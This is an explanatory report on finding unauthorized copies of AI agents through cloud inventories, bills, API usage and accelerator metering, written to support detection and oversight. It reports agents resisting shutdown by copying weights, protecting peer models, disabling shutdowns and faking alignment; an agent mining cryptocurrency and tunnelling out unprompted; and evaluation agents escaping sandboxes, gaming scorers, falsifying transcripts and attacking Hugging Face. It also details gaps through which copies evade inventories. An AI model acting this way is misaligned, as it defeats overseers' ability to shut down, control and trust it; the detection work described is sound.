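# Finding unauthorized copies of AI agents through cloud inventories, bills, API keys and compute metering

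## What an unauthorized copy of an agent is, and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, sending messages, or starting and stopping computers. Many organizations run their agents on machines rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. An agent with enough access to the organization's cloud account could start a second copy of itself there, or leave files from which a copy could start later. Shutting down the original would then not remove the agent. A copy is unauthorized if no person with the authority to approve it has done so.

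A running copy needs a machine, a credential and answers from a model. Some copies also need time on accelerators, the specialized chips, such as GPUs, that run large models. Somebody usually keeps a record of each of these, if only to send a bill, so it should be possible to find unauthorized copies by searching those records. How well this works depends on what counts as a copy, which records exist, and who can check them against a list of approved agents.

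### The parts of an agent and the places it runs

An agent has four parts. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and running it to produce text is called inference. The controlling software, often called a scaffold, passes text to the model and carries out the instructions in its output. Memory is whatever the agent keeps between steps, such as notes, past conversations or a database of earlier results. Credentials are the passwords and keys that let the agent into other systems. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list that also includes hardware and money.

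The parts work in a loop. The software sends the model a block of text containing the agent's instructions, relevant memory and the latest events. The model returns more text, which may include a request to run a command. The software runs the command under the agent's credentials, adds the result to the block and sends it all back to the model. The weights do not change between calls, so the information that distinguishes this agent from others, including its progress on a job, is in the software and memory. A second instance can therefore run on a different machine without anyone moving the weights. It may need only a few megabytes of instructions, notes and keys, and a connection to the same hosted model.

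A hospital might run an agent to schedule operating theatres and reorder supplies. It rents computing from a cloud provider under an account, to which the provider attaches resources, permissions and charges. A large organization may have hundreds of accounts, and each can hold resources in many regions, which are groups of data centers in one part of the world. Staff who check one region at a time can easily miss a machine on another continent. The agent's software runs in a virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer, or in a container, a lighter package holding one program and the files it needs. When the agent or a person asks the provider to create a machine, the provider records the identity behind the request, the action and the time in its audit log.

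For its model, the hospital's agent calls a model provider over the internet. It sends an API key with each call, a secret string that identifies the program and the account to charge. The charge depends on the number of tokens, fragments of text about as long as a short word. (Security engineers also use "token" for a short-lived credential. The fuller name "access token" keeps the two apart.)

### Why a spare copy matters

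Removing an agent from an operational service is disruptive even when it works. The hospital would go back to scheduling theatres by telephone, and a grid operator that turned off an agent used for balancing supply would run with smaller safety margins until engineers took over by hand. Managers might accept that disruption to end a problem, but if a copy is still running somewhere else, the problem continues. It may even get worse, because staff who believe the agent is gone will trust records that the copy is still changing. A copy that has permission to create machines can also restart the agent that staff have just deleted, so staff must remove both at nearly the same moment or revoke a credential that both depend on.

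The essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an extreme version from a role-playing exercise in Washington. The players tried to shut down an openly hostile AI by unplugging servers around the world. Locking everything down took them a few months, and by then the AI was running on a few computers they had not found, so they judged that they had lost. The exercise is not evidence about real systems, and its outcome assumes that an extremely capable AI could run on so little hardware. But it shows how a shutdown can fail even when it covers nearly all the machines.

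*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, gives a more general reason to care about extra copies. It argues that an AI would have to take a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, each a chance to catch it, but very few to launch an unmonitored copy of itself. An agent that already has access to a model's weights and a machine to run them on might need about twenty lines of simple Python. This argument rests on how such systems work rather than on measurements, though experiments on self-replication give evidence of how well current agents can do this. If the argument is right, defenders have only a brief chance to catch the launch, but many more chances to find the copy in usage records, because it uses resources for as long as it runs.

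Verma (2026) makes a related complaint in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. After agents got out of evaluations and reached real systems in summer 2026, she argues, AI companies moved quickly to lock things down, but the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

### Client copies, full copies and dormant copies

A copy is any set of parts, running or stored, from which the agent can keep operating. The resources it needs depend mostly on where the model is hosted.

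A client copy consists of the agent's software and memory, and it calls a model that someone else hosts. It can run on the smallest virtual machine available, or in a container on a machine already used for other work, so its computing costs may be trivial. But each step of its reasoning requires a call to the model, a working credential and a network connection to the provider. Token use grows quickly because, in the simplest design, the software sends the whole history again at each step. If every step adds *k* tokens, then *n* steps send about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per step and 100 steps, that makes roughly five million. Real agents reduce this total by summarizing old history, and providers often charge less for repeated text, but a client copy that does much work will still leave a substantial record of calls.

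A full copy also runs the weights on its own accelerators, so it makes no calls to a model provider. The weights have to fit in the accelerators' memory, and the minimum memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes for each. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, plus room for the text it is processing, which is more than one 80-gigabyte chip can hold. So a full copy of a large model occupies several scarce and expensive chips.

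Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the weights of a closed model stay with its developer and perhaps a few hosting partners. A full copy of a closed model is therefore most plausible inside the developer's own data centers. The hospital's agent could easily copy its memory and keys, but it has no weights to copy. For most cloud customers, the realistic worry is a client copy, or an agent's memory attached to an open-weight model.

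Dormant copies are stored files, machine snapshots or scheduled jobs from which the agent could restart. They use little besides storage, making no calls and occupying no chips. At a few cents per gigabyte, storing a 50-gigabyte snapshot costs a couple of dollars a month. The agent stays dormant until a timer, startup script or recovery rule restarts it, or until someone restores an old backup without knowing what is in it. Ordinary backup systems can also duplicate a dormant copy along with everything else on a disk.

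### Approval as the test

It is often impossible to tell from a copy why an agent made it. An agent might duplicate itself because its instructions told it to keep a service running at all costs, because it read a document containing hidden commands (prompt injection), or because it was trying to outlast a shutdown. The resulting machine may be identical in all three cases. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, leaves aside why systems go rogue and calls the science of misalignment underdeveloped. An administrator who finds an unexplained machine therefore needs a definition that can be applied without knowing the agent's motive. Motive still matters for the search, because an agent that wants to hide its copy will be harder to find than one that was merely overzealous.

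Developers have mostly used a different test, the absence of safeguards. Redwood Research defines a rogue deployment as one that lacks the developer's safety measures, whoever set it up. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a narrower danger, a "persistent rogue internal deployment". In this scenario, the model launches a lasting instance of itself on Anthropic's systems, with reduced safeguards, and operates unmonitored for a sustained period. The definition covers both full copies ("a complete instance with its own accelerator chips") and client copies with specially privileged API access. A footnote puts deployments that last less than a few days in another category, the targeted sabotage of safety research.

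Anthropic considers this difficult for the model, which would have to do useful work for a long time without giving itself away. The company has modest confidence that it would notice. It reasons that compute suitable for running models is so valuable that many employees might come across unwanted accelerator use in the course of their work, and a moderate number might spot heavy privileged API traffic. It rates this as a weak mitigating factor, which seems fair, because employees noticing things offers some protection but much less than systematically comparing what is running with what should be. The rating is Anthropic's own and applies to one model.

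The safeguards test and the approval test give different answers in some cases. Suppose an agent starts a second instance of itself through the company's normal gateway, where a monitor reads every transcript. The instance is unauthorized by the approval test because nobody approved it, but it does not meet Redwood's definition of a rogue deployment because the safety measures are in place. If an employee with the authority to start an agent skips the monitoring out of laziness, Redwood counts the copy as a rogue deployment, although it is authorized by the approval test. The broader sense of "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, is closer to the approval test.

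Approval is the more useful test because an organization can record approvals and compare them with its cloud records. Most cloud customers have no equivalent of an AI developer's internal monitors, but they do keep change requests, tickets and lists of owners.

A valid approval must come from someone who was entitled to give it and understood in substance what they were approving. It must cover this copy, in this place and with these permissions, and still be in force. Technical permission is separate from approval. If the hospital's agent holds a credential that allows it to create machines, every machine it creates will pass the cloud's access checks, whether or not anyone wanted it. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes (the most widely used software for managing containers across many machines), points out that Kubernetes does not distinguish a harmful action by an attacker from the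 same action by an automated identity with too many privileges. CNCF recommends an inventory that records each AI system's business and technical owners, its purpose, the systems it connects to and with what permissions, the model behind it, the date of its last review and a way to revoke its access. An approval that detailed, unlike a general "approved for AI use", can settle whether it covers a given machine.

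### Self-exfiltration, shadow agents and forgotten tests

Sourbut separates four types of rogue activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means getting unauthorized access to somebody else's systems. He says breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and his running example is the 2026 attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He regards full escape and insider infiltration as still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

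These types describe what an agent does, which is a separate question from whether it has been copied. An agent that breaks into a company's cloud account could leave a copy there, but it may not. An approved instance can also misbehave without any copy being made. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into putting malware into an open-source project. People had started those models on purpose, so a search for unapproved machines would have found nothing.

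In self-exfiltration, a model copies its weights to a server outside the developer's control and keeps running there. Anthropic treats this separately from internal deployment, where the copy runs inside the company. An outside copy would need to buy or steal computing power, and might well shut down for lack of money. Redwood Research expects that developers could detect the theft fairly easily because weights are so large, for example by limiting how much data can leave the data center. It expects internal copies to be harder to prevent but easier to stop, since the owner knows where the data center is and can switch the whole thing off. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* ranks the internal case as more urgent because a copy inside the company could reach far more computing power and tamper with the company's own work.

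This contrast largely disappears for a client copy. The hospital's agent could send its memory and an API key to a machine outside the hospital, and the transfer would be no bigger than an email attachment. An upload limit that protects a model's weights would not stop it. The copy would not appear on the hospital's own list of machines, but its calls would still reach a model provider.

Staff also install agents without asking. CNCF uses the term "shadow AI" for any AI tool, model or agent in the software process that lacks formal approval, ownership, risk assessment or monitoring. It says shadow AI rarely begins with a malicious insider and more often with an engineer who wants to work faster. A different assistant installed on a laptop is not a copy of the hospital's agent. If an engineer sets up a second instance of the scheduling agent without permission to try something out, that instance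 does meet the definition of an unauthorized copy. It differs from other unauthorized copies in that a person started it, knows about it and can explain it when asked.

Forgotten test systems were once approved. For example, someone got permission to run an agent for a two-week trial, then changed jobs after the trial ended and left the machine on. The copy became unauthorized when the permission expired, but if the permission had no end date, the copy is still authorized and just has no one looking after it. In the cloud account, a shadow agent, a forgotten test and a copy that an agent made of itself may all appear as a running machine with no current approval. Shadow agents and forgotten tests are probably much more common than copies that agents make of themselves, so investigators will usually find them first.

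### Hard cases

An autoscaler is software that adds machines when demand rises and removes them when it falls. It might run four replicas of the scheduling agent on a Sunday and twelve on a Monday without anyone approving the extra eight. Those eight are still authorized, because a person approved the rule that allows up to twenty replicas of this software in this region. But if the agent edits the rule to raise the limit to forty, no person has approved replicas twenty-one and above, even though the same autoscaler started them in the same way. An investigator would therefore learn more from the audit-log entry for the edit than from the entries for the new machines.

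Hospitals and utilities also keep disaster-recovery standbys, spare systems in another region that can take over when the main one fails. A standby agent is a dormant copy that the organization has approved for emergencies such as a fire or network failure, but not for use after staff remove the main agent because they no longer trust it. The automation that starts the standby typically checks only whether the main system responds. A deliberate shutdown can therefore trigger the standby, which becomes unauthorized as soon as it starts, even though the agent did nothing to cause this. Staff who plan to shut down an agent need to disable its standby first.

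Many agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions. Most of these are not copies. A sub-agent that receives one document to summarize and then ends could not carry on the parent's activity. If the parent passes on its full instructions, its memory and a credential, and the sub-agent outlives the parent, then the sub-agent is a copy, and permission to use sub-agents during a task does not obviously cover creating one. Even a short-lived copy could be unauthorized and pose a risk. Anthropic's few-day threshold makes sense for sorting risks into categories, but Redwood describes a plausible route in which an AI gets ten GPUs for one hour and uses them to take thousands of unrestricted steps in search of a longer-lasting setup.

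Whether a restored session counts as an unauthorized copy depends on what has happened since it was saved. A nurse manager who reopens yesterday's conversation with the agent is continuing an approved activity, even if the software now runs on another machine. If the original session never ended, there are now two instances where people believe there is one. If staff have since withdrawn the agent's approval, restoring the session brings back an agent they decided to remove.

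The same memory can also be attached to a different model. For the purposes of a shutdown, it seems right to count the result as a copy if the new model is capable enough to carry on, which is a matter of degree. Someone who identifies an agent with its weights would call it a new agent, but if it can read the old notes, use the old keys and continue the old plan, the activity that staff tried to stop has not stopped. Investigators who look only for calls to the original model will miss this kind of copy.

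An unauthorized copy is hardest to find from records when the approver was misled. For example, an agent might ask an administrator for a second machine "to hold backup logs" and, once the administrator agrees, install itself there. The administrator approved only log storage, so the copy is unauthorized. But the machine matches a ticket with the owner's name on it, so comparing running machines with approved ones would reveal nothing wrong. Only checking what the machine actually does could uncover the copy. If the administrator had understood that the machine was for a copy and agreed out of poor judgment, the approval would have been valid.

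Redwood's list of people who might run a model without authorization includes a company's senior leaders, who might do so in a struggle with rivals or regulators. Executives can usually get any technical permission they ask for, but cloud records do not show whether they have the authority to run the model. That depends on the organization's rules and perhaps on the law.

### The argument for detection, and who holds the records

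The case for finding copies through records rests on six premises:

1. A copy consumes resources.
2. Someone records the use.
3. Investigators can compare the record with what people approved.
4. The difference stands out from the noise.
5. The records are trustworthy.
6. Investigators find every copy in time.

All six premises have to hold together. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53 percent of the time. But they are probably not independent. An agent with administrator rights can hide its machines among legitimate ones and alter the logs, so the fourth and fifth premises may fail together.

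The difference in the fourth premise, measured use minus the use that approved work accounts for, is called the residual. If a cluster of accelerators logs 1,000 hours in a week and approved jobs account for 960, the residual is 40 hours. That could be a full copy running on a single chip for most of two days, or it could be sloppy bookkeeping. If honest bookkeeping errors commonly reach 50 hours a week, a 40-hour residual is almost no evidence of a copy. A dormant copy weakens the argument at the first premise, because it consumes so little.

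The sixth premise is more demanding than the others. For targeted sabotage of safety research, Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because those catches would set off a search for the others. It does not make the same argument for rogue deployments, where it says that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. Finding one copy does not show how many others there are.

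Someone holds records of nearly every running copy, but the person looking for the copy often doesn't have them. A model provider serves a model to customers, and an AI developer trains it. They are often the same company, but a cloud provider may also serve a developer's model under its own accounts.

| Who holds records | Client copy | Full copy | Dormant copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Machines, audit logs and bills in its own accounts; usage reports for its own API keys | The same, plus accelerator hours | Lists of files, snapshots and scheduled jobs; small storage charges |
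| Cloud provider | Machines, charges and network connections across all its customers | Which account holds which accelerators, and for how long | Stored volumes and schedules, usually without knowledge of their contents |
| Model provider | Each call: the key, the time, the number of tokens, sometimes the text | Nothing | Nothing until it restarts and calls a model |
| AI developer | The model provider's records, where it serves the model itself | Job and accelerator records in its own data centers; nothing elsewhere | Stored weights and logs of access to them, in its own systems |
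| Outside observer | Possibly traffic to model providers; keys leaked in public code | Possibly public traces of a server that faces the internet | Almost nothing |

The customer is normally the only party that knows what it approved, but it can see only its own accounts. If a client copy runs in a stranger's account on a stolen key, the hospital's records may show no trace of it. The evidence is then split between the cloud provider, which sees a small machine whose bill somebody pays, and the model provider, which sees ordinary calls made with a valid key. Neither would look odd by itself. Outsiders are in an even worse position. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting an AI system's replication across infrastructure as low from public sources and high with a regulator's access to closed data.

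## Evidence that agents copy themselves or take computing power without permission

Searching cloud records takes staff time, so organizations need to know how likely a search is to find anything. None of the studies and incident reports below contains a confirmed case of an agent keeping hidden spare copies of itself in an organization's cloud accounts. However, researchers have shown that agents can copy themselves when told to. Agents have also taken computing power unprompted and, in staged tests, moved model weights unprompted.

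### Copying on instruction

The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, an early set of tests for self-replication, in 2025. It split the task into four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting a model up on new machines, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts would score about 50 percent if the attempts are independent. RepliBench also scored the parts separately, so it did not show that any model could complete all four in sequence.

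Air and colleagues, at the security research group Palisade Research, tested the whole process with a single prompt. It told an agent to break into a named server, obtain login details and install a working model there along with its agent software. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests. The success rates in the table exclude refusals.

| Model | Refusals | Other runs | Full control of target | Weights moved | Working model installed |
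|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 77 | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent between models released nine months apart. With 36 runs per model, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 18 percent and 65 to 90 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Excluding refusals changes the rate more for some models than for others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs it did not refuse (33 percent), but it refused another 46, so it succeeded in about 15 percent of all 82 runs.

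Nearly all of the improvement in the Claude models was in the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 already took full control of the target every time but usually failed to move the weights, while Opus 4.6 moved them in every run in which it had control. These later steps are more worrying for a cloud customer than the break-in, because an agent with permission to create machines does not need to break into one. In earlier work that Air and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave an agent direct access to the target machine, and Qwen2.5-32B, a much older open-weight model, copied itself in 70 percent of attempts.

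The 81 percent figure is for Opus 4.6 installing the weights of another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (about 119 gigabytes), because Anthropic does not release Opus 4.6's own weights. The Qwen models did copy their own weights. The experiment did not test client copies, which would probably be easier to make.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, the copy there installed another in Finland, and that one installed another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened. The four machines came from three cloud providers, so no single provider's records could have shown the whole chain.

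Longer chains would be much harder to sustain at the success rates Palisade measured. In a separate series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at the first copy, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, though the targets also differed. At those rates, three single attempts in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand tries, though an agent that fails can try again. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator that shows how copies might spread in a worst case. Totals from such a simulation are best read as upper limits. If every copy made one more each hour, there would be 1,024 after ten hours, but this assumes that no attempt fails and that another vulnerable machine with suitable chips is always available. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle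 outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step.

The targets were also weak. Each had one easy flaw, none had the usual defenses such as intrusion detection, and each stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own. These are good reasons to doubt that a self-copying agent could spread across the internet today. They apply less to an agent that already has an administrator's credential in its owner's cloud account. In that case, the biggest difference between the experiment and the real risk is that Palisade told its agents to replicate.

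Air and colleagues also list traces that a copy might leave in the records, including large file transfers, unusual accelerator use, new model-serving programs and network scanning. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying them from the first machine. A limit on uploads from that machine would not have caught this. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the security firm Mandiant put the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at 10 days in 2024.

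### Copying and taking computing power unasked

Evidence that agents replicate without being told to comes mostly from tests that gave them a reason to, several of which Air and colleagues summarize. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put language models under operational pressure and gave them access to a group of machines, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that some models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developers would replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

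The control result suggests that the situation mattered a great deal. The AI Security Institute reports no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. So a hospital running an agent on routine work should probably not expect it to copy itself for no reason, though an instruction that is part of that work, such as to keep a service running, can give it one.

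A case at Alibaba is more informative about real operations because nobody staged it. Engineers there were training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that scores well across many attempted tasks. They report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

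The engineers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the actions that caused it. It had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could let someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. It had also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training. The prompts had not asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

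*Let It Flow* is good evidence that an agent can take accelerator time without instructions, but not evidence of self-copying, because the agent it describes misused machines its developers were already running it on. The account is also the company's own, and it gives no figure for the diverted GPU hours, so it is hard to judge how visible the theft would have been in usage records.

The first warning came from the firewall, not from any measure of the training itself. Mining takes GPU time away from training, so careful accounting should in principle have shown GPU time that training didn't explain. But mining also has to communicate with systems outside the cluster, and the firewall flagged that traffic. A full copy of the agent that ran only inside the cluster might not produce any such traffic. Even with the firewall alerts, the engineers needed a second set of records to learn that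 their own agent was responsible.

An agent may also preserve a different agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect another model against their users' instructions. Every model they tested did so in some way, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Models deliberately put errors in their answers, changed system settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to be aligned, and in some cases copied model weights elsewhere.

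The setting was artificial. Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* reports that in one kind of task, the researchers asked a model to delete the files on a server due to be decommissioned. The agent in such a scenario directly controls whether the other model survives, which seldom happens in ordinary cloud work. A model may also treat the scenario as a test or a story, and act as a character in it would. The researchers were unsure what caused the behavior. Fortune (2026) quotes them suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". They also found more of this behavior when models knew that other models existed in the scenario.

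Investigators need to know where to find evidence of a copy more than they need to know why it was made. If a maintenance agent saves a scheduling agent's files before the scheduling agent is shut down, it creates a dormant copy, but the audit log will record the maintenance agent's credential. Staff who search only for the scheduling agent's actions will miss the copy.

### The Hugging Face incident

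OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but there were so many that the attack could easily be mistaken for mass self-copying. The company was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and had started tens of thousands of agents in what were meant to be isolated environments. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated at OpenAI's offices with help from Redwood Research.

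The 1,200 agents were approved instances that misbehaved. METR concluded that all or the vast majority of the agents in the attack had started with ExploitGym tasks, so people at OpenAI had launched them on purpose. About 95 percent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

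METR also drew a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that agents with known transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. A copy running outside the evaluation would have produced messages with no matching transcript, so there cannot have been many copies posting heavily. The check is less informative about copies that only read messages or posted rarely, especially because many transcripts had small gaps.

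The agents did leave things behind that outlasted individual runs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders removed 22 administrator accounts on July 20 and shut down six pods that models had created. (A pod is a container, or a small group of containers, that Kubernetes manages as a unit.) OpenAI says agents used a pod of this kind to get deeper access to the underlying machines. Such a pod is a foothold, and it counts as a copy only if it also holds what the agent needs to continue operating.

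The message board came closer to being a copy because it worked as a shared memory, which let a new agent take over a project from an older one. The agent that founded the board gave its research on cheating to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent later directed hundreds of others. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code from the earlier activity in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Neither handover required an agent to launch a second instance of itself, because OpenAI's evaluation system kept starting new ones. An organization that stops every running instance but leaves the notes and keys in place may see the same activity resume in the next approved run.

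Identifying the agents' owner took nine days from July 11, when the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The intrusion continued until July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous AI agent system. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face.

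OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store in its investigation. The companies compared their evidence and confirmed the connection within a day.

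Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise that included an account the agents had created. OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some fixes, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The activity appeared in the records each time, but knowing that the traffic came from an approved evaluation probably made it look less serious than it was.

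The agents also tampered with some of the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which an agent ran a different command from the one the transcript showed. All the examples it found were small tests, and the agents' aim in them was to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler tampering. A transcript of an agent's commands is therefore weaker evidence than a log from a system that the agent cannot change.

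OpenAI did not find everything at once, even though it controlled the models and the machines they ran on. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down. On July 29, OpenAI found another version of the model still available and shut it down. OpenAI says only that this version had little traffic, which is not evidence that an agent had hidden a copy. The incident shows that a search can miss a version for six days without anyone trying to hide it, and a client copy with little traffic would be easy to miss in the same way.

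### How much the lack of confirmed cases means

To confirm a case of unauthorized copying, investigators would need to find a running or stored copy and show that an agent made it and that nobody approved it. Palisade's copies do not qualify because researchers asked for them. ROME took computing power but, as far as its developers report, did not copy itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not qualify either, because OpenAI launched them.

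The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that hidden copies do not exist, because a case becomes public only if someone looks for the copy, finds it, recognizes what it is and tells others. Suppose that each hidden copy had a 5 percent chance of being reported publicly, independently of the others. Ten hidden copies would then produce no public report about 60 percent of the time. The true chance is unknown, but it is probably low wherever organizations do not compare what is running with what they approved. But if agents were leaving copies in thousands of companies' accounts, even a 5 percent chance would have produced many reports by now. The evidence so far is therefore much more consistent with hidden copies being rare or absent than with their being common.

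## Comparing what runs in the cloud with what was approved

An organization can look for unauthorized copies by comparing an inventory of everything in its cloud accounts with a record of what somebody with authority approved. Anything in the inventory without a matching approval needs an explanation. This comparison can miss a copy if the inventory is incomplete or an approval is too broad.

### Building the inventory

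The hospital's investigators would start with a list of cloud accounts (called accounts in Amazon's AWS, subscriptions in Microsoft's Azure and projects in Google Cloud). They need a fresh list each time, because an agent with enough access could have opened a new account since the last one was made. A scanner that stays logged in can also miss new accounts. Azure Resource Graph, for example, searches resources across the subscriptions available at login, and Microsoft says that users must refresh their session to see resources in a newer subscription.

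The investigators then query every account in every region. AWS lists 34 regions where its configuration service can combine data from many accounts, plus two for US government work. With 200 accounts, the 34 regions give 6,800 combinations of account and region, so investigators rely on services that collect the results. The table is based on Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS documentation for four of these services.

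| Service | What one query can cover | How current the results are | What investigators can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Asset Inventory | A project, a folder of projects or the whole organization | Almost all updates appear within minutes; 35 days of changes | A rare update that the service fails to record |
| Azure Resource Graph | Every subscription the caller can read | Updated by change notices and regular full scans; 14 days of changes | Subscriptions the caller cannot read |
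| AWS Resource Explorer | One region, or more regions and accounts once someone turns that on | Minutes to hours for the first full index, then minutes | Older resources without labels, if setup is incomplete |
| AWS Config | All accounts and regions where someone has enabled it | Continuous or daily, as the customer chooses | Accounts where nobody enabled it |

Missing permissions are a particular problem because the results can look complete. If a program queries 200 Azure subscriptions but has access to only 150, it gets the resources in those 150 and no sign that the rest are missing. AWS also gives partial results to a user in an account where nobody has finished the setup, according to its *Understanding the immediate resource discovery experience*. These results include all resources with tags, which are labels such as "owner: surgery", but only those untagged resources created after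 the feature's release in October 2025. Investigators looking for forgotten machines would therefore miss an untagged test machine from early 2025.

A search also returns only the resource types that the tool supports. In August 2025, AWS (2025) added 120 types to Resource Explorer, including some from Bedrock, its service for hosted models and agents, and SageMaker, its service for training and running models. Before then, a search for one of those types would have come back empty even if such resources existed.

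Virtual machines are only part of the inventory. A Kubernetes cluster may appear as a handful of machines while running hundreds of containers, so investigators also list the containers and scheduled jobs in each cluster. They list functions too, small programs that the provider runs on demand without the customer managing a machine. To find dormant copies, they include timers, disk snapshots, backups and the images from which new machines and containers start. The provider's lists do not show timers inside a virtual machine's own operating system or an additional agent process on a machine that already runs something else.

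The last step is to match each item to an owner and an approval. Tags are the easiest source for the owner, though anyone who can create a machine can usually write anything in its tags. The audit log is better evidence because the provider records which identity made the request. But that identity may be an automated service. For example, when a customer asks AWS to build a group of resources from a template, AWS makes further requests on the customer's behalf and logs them as coming from a service. The investigators then have to trace those requests back to the person or agent that submitted the template.

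### Subtracting what was approved

Let *O* be the set of resources that the investigators observed and *A* the set that somebody validly approved. The candidates for unauthorized copies are the set difference

*U* = *O* \ *A*,

which means everything in *O* that is not in *A*. The reverse difference, *A* \ *O*, contains approved resources that the investigators did not observe. Many of these will have been deleted. But if one is still running, the inventory has a gap, and *U* may be missing copies for the same reason. This makes a cheap check: the hospital can pick twenty machines it knows are running, in different accounts and regions, and see whether all twenty appear in *O*.

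*A* is usually the weaker of the two lists. The provider generates most of *O* automatically, since it has to know what exists to run it and charge for it. *A* depends on people writing things down, often in tickets and emails that describe a purpose, such as "a server for the theatre scheduling trial". An approval normally comes before the machine exists, so it can't contain the machine's identifier, and somebody has to link the two later. Permissions expire and owners change jobs without anyone updating the ticket. Investigators also have to match each replica that an autoscaler starts to an approved rule and check that the total is within the rule's limit.

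Even a low rate of paperwork errors produces many false leads. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 resources, one of which is an unauthorized copy, and staff cannot find the paperwork for 2 percent of the others. *U* then contains about 101 resources, 100 of them harmless. At 20 minutes each, checking them all takes about 34 hours. Halving the paperwork errors would nearly halve that time, but a more thorough scanner would not reduce it.

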